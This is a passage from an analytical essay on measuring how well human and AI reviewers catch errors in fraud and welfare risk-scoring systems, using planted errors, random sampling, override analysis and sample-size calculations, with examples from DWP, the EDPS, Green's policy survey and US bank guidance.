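The AI would compare the documents with the caseworker's entries and the benefit calculation. It could detect wages mistyped from a payslip because the file contains both figures, but if an applicant never mentioned a second job, the file probably contains no trace of it. Chohlas-Wood classified 15 causes of error as detectable, including arithmetic mistakes and failures to follow up on inconsistent information, and seven as undetectable, including unreported income and false statements from other people the agency consulted.

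In the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the detectable errors, and one flag in five is false. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Of the 49 jurisdictions in the study (48 states and Washington, D.C.), 27 start at or above the 6% threshold. Chohlas-Wood then changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Jurisdictions that AI flags alone bring below 6% |
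|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 of 27 |
| AI flags every detectable error | 21 of 27 |
| Reviewers correct every real error that the AI flags | 21 of 27 |
| AI can detect fewer types of error | 14 of 27 |
| AI can also detect unreported and withheld information | 27 of 27 |

Perfect detection helps only two more jurisdictions, while extending the same imperfect check to more types of error helps eight. Chohlas-Wood writes, "Perfect detection does not make otherwise invisible error types detectable."

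The arithmetic is simple. If a share *s* of the wrongly paid money comes from detectable errors, the AI flags a share *a* of it and reviewers correct a share *h* of what the AI flags, then an initial error rate *E* falls to about

*E* × (1 − *s* × *a* × *h*).

A state might have an error rate of 10%, with only 30% of the money in error detectable. If reviewers detected 80% of that money and corrected 80% of what they detected, the rate would fall to about 8.1%. If they detected and corrected all of it, the rate would still be 7%. Training the reviewers or improving the AI therefore could not get the rate below 6%, the level at which the state has to pay. The state would need to check cases against other information, such as wage records from employers.

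The study also tests risk scores, which show reviewers which cases probably contain an error but not where in the file to look. Reviewing by risk score brings 25 jurisdictions below the threshold, and combining scores with AI flags brings 26. Where both methods succeed, using scores alone typically costs about seven times as much. Even if the scores identified every case with an error, using them alone would cost about three times as much, because reviewers would still have to search each file. A fraud analyst who sees a score of 560 but no indication of what might be wrong has much the same problem.

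These results depend on assumptions, because nobody has yet shown that AI can flag such errors reliably. Chohlas-Wood also personally decided which causes are detectable, and acknowledges that the categories are broad. But readers can see each choice in a table and dispute it, which they cannot do when a risk assessment lists only "human review".

The assumption about ordinary human review is much more generous. When a reviewer spends ten minutes on one part of a case, such as earned income, the simulation assumes a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part, including income that the applicant never reported. It is unclear how a reviewer with the same file would discover a job that left no trace in it. A phone call or a wage database might reveal the job, but the reviewer would have to make that enquiry within the ten minutes. If reviewers could correct only errors visible in the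 file, risk-based review would have the same limit as the AI, and fewer than 25 jurisdictions might get below the threshold.

DWP could do a similar exercise with figures it already has. The National Audit Office reports that estimated overpayments in 2025–26 were £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion from officials' mistakes. Officials' mistakes are presumably the easiest to find in the department's own records, but they make up only about 11% of the total. Much of the rest comes from people who gave false or incomplete information, so a reviewer would often need evidence from outside the file.

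However, the error categories also need checking. DWP blames some overpayments on claimants who misreported their income from other benefits, although it pays those benefits and knows the amounts. The auditor thinks these should count as official errors. Across the benefits that DWP measured in 2025–26, failing to take account of other benefits caused an estimated £62 million in overpayments. A reviewer with access to DWP's payment records could have seen the correct income.

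## Why the match is seldom tested, and how it can be

A city that names its caseworkers as the safeguard against wrong records could show them some wrong records and count how many they notice. Organisations that use fraud scores seldom publish results from such a test, and most have probably never run one. One reason is that in ordinary work they can't tell which recommendations were wrong.

### Missing outcomes

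An online merchant usually learns within weeks or months whether an order it approved was fraudulent, because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. It doesn't learn this about orders it declines, because a thief and an honest customer will both try another shop, and the merchant's records will look the same either way.

If the system recommends approving or declining each order in the review band, the merchant can see only part of its analysts' record.

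| Recommendation | Analyst approves (outcome known) | Analyst declines (outcome unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Frauds here are errors the analyst missed | Frauds here are errors the analyst caught |
| Decline | Honest orders here are errors the analyst caught | Honest orders here are errors the analyst missed |

To calculate a hit rate, the merchant needs to know how many errors the analysts caught and how many they missed, but in each row it knows only one of these. For example, the system might recommend declining 1,000 orders, of which the analysts approve 200, and 190 of those turn out to be honest. If 80 of the 800 declined orders were also honest, the analysts caught 190 of 270 errors, or 70%. If 400 were honest, they caught 190 of 590, or 32%. The merchant's records don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

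Some organisations treat the reviewers' own decisions as the right answers. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, counts a referral as correct if an employee refuses the request. A hit rate calculated this way can't show how well reviewers catch errors, because every override counts as fixing an error and every accepted recommendation counts as right. The hit rate will be 100% and the false-alarm rate zero, even if the reviewer decides by tossing a coin.

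### What an override rate can mean

Organisations do know how often their reviewers disagree with the system, and they sometimes offer this figure as evidence. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was.

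The 95% figure is compatible with almost any quality of review. Suppose that a system makes 2,000 recommendations and reviewers override 100 of them.

| Reviewers and system | Wrong recommendations | Errors fixed | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers who are right half the time they object | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
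| Reviewers who object at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Reviewers who object only to obvious errors of a bad system | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell these four apart.

A higher override rate is no easier to interpret. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites several official guidance documents warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This gives organisations a reason to want more overrides. But if only 100 of 2,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers make the 200 overrides their managers expect, at least half of those overrides will be mistakes. Green argues that an agency that trusts an algorithm only if people override it often should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

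### Rules that require a person to be there

Few rules push organisations to find out more. Green examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and found that they take three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Typical example | What an agency can do and still comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The GDPR's Article 22 | Add a person who has little influence |
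| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact cases | Let staff override the system, whether or not their overrides are right |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | Provide authority, explanations and training without measuring their effect |

Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern risk scores used by US courts and child-protection agencies. In one, Allegheny County wrote that its child-welfare score had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. This confidence had some basis, since the hotline workers did compensate for many wrong scores during the software fault. But the county relied on that discretion for years without knowing the scores were wrong.

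None of the policies Green examined required an agency to test how well people and the algorithm work together before using the algorithm. Green's two main criticisms are that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms and that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms seem safe to use. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers checking live facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

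The conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too broad for fraud review. Many of the studies behind it measured whether people improved a prediction using the same facts as the algorithm, where a reviewer has least to add. Green mentions the Allegheny County evidence as an exception, and it matters here because those workers had records and phone calls that the score did not reflect. The survey also predates the final version of the EU's AI Act. The finding about missing tests is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how good reviewers are.

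The EDPS lists twelve flawed assumptions organisations make about oversight. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand over unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the beliefs that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that a person's presence means the decision isn't automated. The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

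One of the seven is that human oversight can make up for a system's defects. Organisations that assume this may put less effort into testing the system itself, which helps to explain why testing is rare. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe treatments for cancer patients. Its providers relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS illustrates ten of the assumptions with real cases like this one and the other two with studies of clinicians. The real cases show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often they do.

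British organisations seem to rely heavily on unmeasured human checks. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the UK regulator's draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. In financial services, 55% of AI applications involve some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those run without human involvement.

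These figures count the organisations that check and don't measure how many errors they catch. The survey also covers AI of all kinds, much of which makes no decisions about people. The ICO concludes that practice varies widely and that clearer guidance would help. It considered describing degrees of human involvement in detail and reviewing the available technical and organisational measures, but judged this more ambitious option too difficult to deliver. None of the four options it compared included measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

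### Who pays for a test and who pays for an error

An organisation that tests its reviewers pays the full cost and may not like the result. If reviewers catch 20% of wrong records, the organisation has written proof that its main safeguard is weak. The result could also change its legal position. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making, a description that depends on meaningful human involvement. That description might be harder to defend if a test showed that the reviewers had no useful influence.

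An organisation has less reason to test the safeguard because the harm from its failure often falls on others. The ICO points out that when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often suffer the delays, stress or unfair outcomes. A merchant has some reason to care, since it loses sales when it wrongly blocks customers, but a claimant who wrongly loses benefits can't switch to another welfare agency.

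A named reviewer also protects the people above them from blame, because an agency can credit the algorithm when things go well and blame an employee when they don't. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to someone else. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use it.

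Managers may not want reviewers to catch errors. Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency sent debt notices between 2016 and 2019 to people whose reported income did not match their tax records. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. A test would have exposed the problem quickly, but the same managers who set the targets would have had to order it.

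### How US banks were told to study overrides

Bank regulators took a more demanding approach for 15 years. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC (2011), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued SR 11-7, joint guidance on the risks of using models. They described overrides as a sign that a model "is not performing as intended or has limitations". Banks were to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. The OCC considered a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, a likely sign that the model needed revision.

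Each override then counts as evidence about the model as well as a correction to one case, so a merchant could learn from the parcel-locker orders that its model needs retraining.

The EU's capital rules for banks go further in one respect. As quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA), they require a bank to analyse what happened to loans whose internal rating a person overrode, including the results for each person responsible.

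Such an analysis works better for approvals than for refusals. If a loan officer approves an applicant whom the score would have refused, the bank can see whether the borrower repays, but if the officer refuses an applicant with a good score, there is no repayment to observe. FICO, which sells credit scores, suggests in *Model Management Best Practices* that a lender with many such refusals should approve a small portion of them and track whether those borrowers repay.

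Analysing overrides also leaves out the wrong scores that nobody questioned, so it can't produce a hit rate. Still, a bank that does this learns whether its staff's objections were right, which most of the policies in Green's survey don't require.

In April 2026 the US regulators replaced the guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains no passage on overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened and, where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, using outcomes to evaluate that judgment. A bank could evaluate its reviewers the same way, but the guidance doesn't recommend this. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

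At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). When it introduced that guidance, the OCC (1997) warned that "excessive overrides" could undermine a scoring model. Large banks may well continue to analyse overrides because the results are useful to them, but the clearest official US instruction to do so is no longer in force.

### Planting errors

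The most direct test is to create errors on purpose. The EDPS describes software called Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals to the X-ray images that security staff examine. If a screener misses one, the software points it out immediately, so the test also serves as training.

A fraud team could copy closed cases whose outcome it knows, change one fact in each copy and put the copies in the queue. It should also add unchanged copies so it can measure the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

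Reviewers should also record why they object. A reviewer who declines an order because the price looks suspicious has not noticed that someone changed the account's age. In Allegheny County, such notes would have helped show whether the hotline workers had recognised the incorrect scores.

To test whether a risk assessment names the right people, the organisation has to plant each type of error the assessment lists. Some of these errors cannot be planted in a single file.

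| Listed risk | What the tester plants | Who should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | A closed case in which a ten-year-old account appears as two days old | Reviewer |
| Mistaken identity | A closed case with a fraud report about someone else of the same name | Reviewer |
| Innocent explanation | A fictional customer, played by a colleague, who can explain the address if asked | Reviewer |
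| More false alarms in one group | A copy of last quarter's results with twice as many honest people flagged in one group | Analyst who compares groups |
| Scores that overstate the risk | A copy of the results with half as many frauds at each score | Analyst who compares scores with outcomes |
| Missed fraud | Past frauds, altered so that the model scores them as safe | Whoever checks low-scoring cases |

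If the assessment lists "human review" as the answer to missed fraud, the hit rate in the last test will be zero, because the system approves the planted orders automatically and no reviewer sees them. The organisation learns at once, without having to judge anyone's skill, that it named the wrong safeguard.

The serious weakness of planted errors is that someone has to think of them. A tester who plants only misplaced commas and two-day-old accounts learns how well reviewers catch those, but the real errors may be subtler or of a kind nobody has listed.

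### Reviewing the same case twice

A second reviewer can reveal errors that nobody planted. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which a colleague sees the first reviewer's decision and confirms or challenges it, from parallel review, in which both decide without knowing what the other thinks. Parallel review is the better test because the second reviewer can't simply agree with the first. If the second reviewer also works without the score, comparing the two sets of decisions gives some idea of how much the score influences the first reviewer.

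Two independent reviewers also make it possible to estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose that one reviewer finds 60 wrong records in a batch of cases, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 30 of the first reviewer's 60 errors, which suggests a hit rate of 50%. If the 50 errors that the second reviewer found are half of the total, there were about 100. In general, the estimate is

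total errors = (found by first × found by second) / found by both.

The first reviewer's hit rate is then about 60%, and the two of them together missed about 20 errors.

This works only if the reviewers miss errors independently. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are hard for anyone to find, so two reviewers tend to find the same ones. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low, and both reviewers appear to find a larger share of the errors than they do. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither could see, such as a higher false positive rate in one group.

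### Investigating a random sample

To fill in the missing outcomes, an organisation has to investigate some cases regardless of their score or the reviewer's decision. According to BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, a few large lenders did this by approving every applicant for a brief period and giving low credit limits to those they would normally have refused. They could then see how many of these people repaid.

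The merchant whose analysts declined 800 orders could pick 100 of them at random and check whether they were honest, either by letting them through or by asking the card's bank to contact the cardholder. If 30 of the 100 turn out to be honest, the share among all 800 is probably between 21% and 39%, or about 168 to 312 orders. The analysts had caught 190 errors, so their hit rate is probably between 38% and 53%. Before the sample, it could have been 32% or 70%.

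Letting the orders through would be expensive. If the average order is worth $100 and an approved fraud costs three times the order's value, the 70 frauds in the sample would cost $21,000. Contacting the cardholders would probably cost much less, although some would not reply and a few thieves would give convincing answers.

A welfare agency would need to investigate a random sample of the people it does not normally investigate, including those with low scores. Of these tests, only this one can show how much fraud the model misses, and it also provides training data that past suspicion has not distorted. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect and does nothing for people outside the sample, so random investigation can measure a safeguard but cannot replace it. The EDPS also recommends samples that represent different groups.

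### Checking for outside information

The merchant could run ExpertTest every quarter on pairs of orders with the same score. The test swaps the analysts' decisions within each pair to see whether the decisions get worse. If swapping made no difference, the analysts would probably be adding nothing to the score, and the merchant could ask whether they need better information or more time.

The missing outcomes are a problem here too, because a pair is informative only if the analyst approved one order and declined the other, and the merchant doesn't know whether the declined order was honest. The hospital study avoided this because the researchers could see what happened to patients whether or not the doctors had admitted them. A merchant could use the randomly sampled orders instead, since it learns whether those were honest whatever the analyst decided.

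ExpertTest doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Analysts who recognise one unusual kind of honest customer might clearly pass the test while missing most wrong records. It also can't replace testing reviewers with planted errors, because a reviewer with no outside information may still be good at comparing the model's inputs with the original records.

### How many cases a test needs

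The number of wrong recommendations needed to estimate a hit rate *H* to within a margin *m* is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *H* × (1 − *H*) / *m*².

The 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. For a hit rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 96. An organisation that waits for errors to occur naturally needs many more cases, because most recommendations are right. If 5% are wrong, it has to establish the truth about roughly 1,900 cases to find 96 errors.

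| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Cases needed for a margin of 10 points | Cases needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 640 | 2,560 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |

The large merchant's analysts get about 600 orders a day from the review band, so they receive 1,900 cases in just over three days. A city that refers 500 people a month would need almost four months to collect as many. To measure the hit rate for one type of error that affects 1% of cases, the city would need 19 months, and the model might change in that time.

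Planting errors avoids most of this. The city needs 96 planted errors of each type, plus a similar number of unchanged copies. For one type, that is 192 extra cases, which over a year would add about 3% to the caseworkers' load of 6,000.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate from natural cases because most recommendations are right. If 5% of 1,900 recommendations are wrong, about 1,800 are right, and an estimated false-alarm rate near 10% would be accurate to within about 1.4 points. This precision is useful because even a small false-alarm rate can cancel out the benefit of review.

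A test with 96 planted errors can measure how well a team catches errors, but it is too small to measure each member. If ten reviewers split the errors, each would see about ten, and the result for a reviewer who caught five would have a margin of error of about 31 points either way. Such figures are too imprecise to justify ranking or punishing individuals. The EU rule on overrides for each responsible person has the same problem if that person overrides only a few ratings a year.

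Smaller tests can still expose a complete failure. If reviewers miss all 20 planted errors, their true hit rate is very probably below 14%. An organisation can then conclude, without testing another 76 errors, that it should not list these reviewers as the safeguard against that risk.

### Objections to testing

Planted errors need not harm real people if the organisation uses copies of closed cases and blocks any decision about them from taking effect. Changing a real claimant's record to see who notices would be indefensible. Random investigations are harder to justify because they burden people whom nobody suspects. A welfare agency can reduce the burden by starting with records it already has, asking for as few documents as possible and continuing payments during the check. It should also compare this burden with what happens without a test, because a model that wrongly refers thousands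 of people a year already burdens innocent people, and the agency doesn't know how many.

Random sampling cannot be used for some decisions. A child-protection agency, for example, could not ignore a random selection of alarming reports to see what happened to the children. But it could have a second team review some reports independently, or plant fictional reports among the real ones.

The amount of work depends heavily on the test. The merchant's analysts could review 192 cases, some with planted errors and some unchanged, in about three and a half hours, though preparing the cases would take longer. Finding out which of 1,900 real cases were fraudulent might take several people months. An organisation with little money should therefore begin with planted errors, then investigate randomly selected cases where a risk concerns cases that reviewers never see.

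A more difficult objection is that reviewers who expect planted errors may look harder and object more often. The test can also make errors more common. If a tester adds 96 errors to 1,900 cases of which 5% were already wrong, nearly 10% of the cases in the queue are wrong. Reviewers who notice this have good reason to become more suspicious.

The measured hit rate may therefore be higher than the normal one. This casts more doubt on a good result than on a bad one, since reviewers who miss most errors when they are especially alert will probably not do better when they relax. An organisation can also run the test permanently, with a few planted errors every week, so that the extra vigilance becomes part of normal work. The EDPS recommends the X-ray method partly because people who monitor a system that rarely fails tend to lose concentration.

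### Mandatory tests, public approval and better working conditions

Since organisations have little incentive to test, lawmakers could make testing compulsory. Before using a model, and at intervals afterwards, an agency would have to show what share of each type of error its reviewers catch. The rule is simple, and a regulator could check compliance. But organisations would choose the tests and could plant errors that are easy to find. A regulator could reduce this problem by selecting some of the planted errors itself and requiring separate results for every risk for which a reviewer is named. Publishing the results would also help. The EDPS lists this among measures, proposed by the legal scholar Johann Laux, that treat reviewers as fallible and build checks around them.

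Green would start earlier, by asking whether a government agency should use the algorithm at all. Before adopting it, the agency would have to write a public justification covering how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much human discretion the decision needs. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency could rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, the agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions.

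That evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the agency's own staff, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. An elected body or a public consultation would then have to approve the plan. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

The proposal puts responsibility on the leaders who choose the system, which mandatory tests alone would not do. It also addresses objections that don't depend on how well reviewers catch errors. Someone who thinks a city should not profile benefit recipients will not change their mind because its caseworkers catch 90% of wrong records. Green worries that effective oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. But the proposal covers only governments, so it would not apply to the merchant or a bank. Public approval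 is also a weak check on technical claims if no one on the council can judge the experiments, and approval given before launch provides little assurance about a model that drifts two years later. The two remedies would work best together, with test results as part of the justification.

Neither will raise the hit rate if staff have reasons to keep quiet. The EDPS reports that some local managers in the Polish employment offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A test might have shown that employees there rarely corrected the algorithm, but more training would not have changed that. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers secure jobs, enough time and a workplace where they can object without fear. It also wants organisations to examine the whole system after a failure, instead of asking only why one person did not stop it.

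Relations between colleagues also affect whether reviewers report what they notice. An analyst who sees ten odd parcel-locker orders may report them all if she can easily talk to the model's developers, but none if she has to fill in a form for each. Better relations help most with errors that reviewers already notice. They cannot reveal a gap between groups that no one has calculated, and colleagues who get on well can still make the same mistake.

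### AI reviewers

An organisation might prefer to replace the human reviewer with another AI system. A language model can read all 111 of the merchant's features, compare each with the original record, and check the ten-thousandth order the same way as the first. It could catch some wrong inputs that a person with a minute per case would miss.

An AI reviewer needs the same tests as a human one. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the AI catches 90% of those errors, it must overturn fewer than 4.7% of the right ones to improve accuracy. Testing it is cheaper than testing people, because an organisation can run thousands of planted errors through it without using staff time. Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-assistance errors used an assumed figure for the share that AI would flag, and tests with planted errors can replace such assumptions with measurements.

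An AI reviewer may also share the fraud model's mistakes. If both learned from investigations concentrated in one district, both will treat people there as suspicious, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An estimate that relies on the two reviewers being independent would then be badly misleading. The AI reviewer also can't find a difference between groups by reading every feature of one case, so someone would still have to give it the results of many cases and ask it to compare them.

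The rules for this arrangement are unsettled. The new US guidance for banks excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls themselves, and the OCC says regulators will ask for information about how banks use such systems. Under the GDPR, an AI reviewer would not count as the human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22.

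The biggest limitation is that an AI reviewer with only the model's inputs has no outside information. It may use the same 111 features better than the fraud model does, but those features can't show that the unfamiliar address belongs to the customer's sister. The merchant could let it write to customers or ask the card's bank for confirmation. It would then have to tell honest answers from thieves' answers, as a human analyst does. The merchant could measure how well it does this by including some fictional thieves among the customers it contacts.
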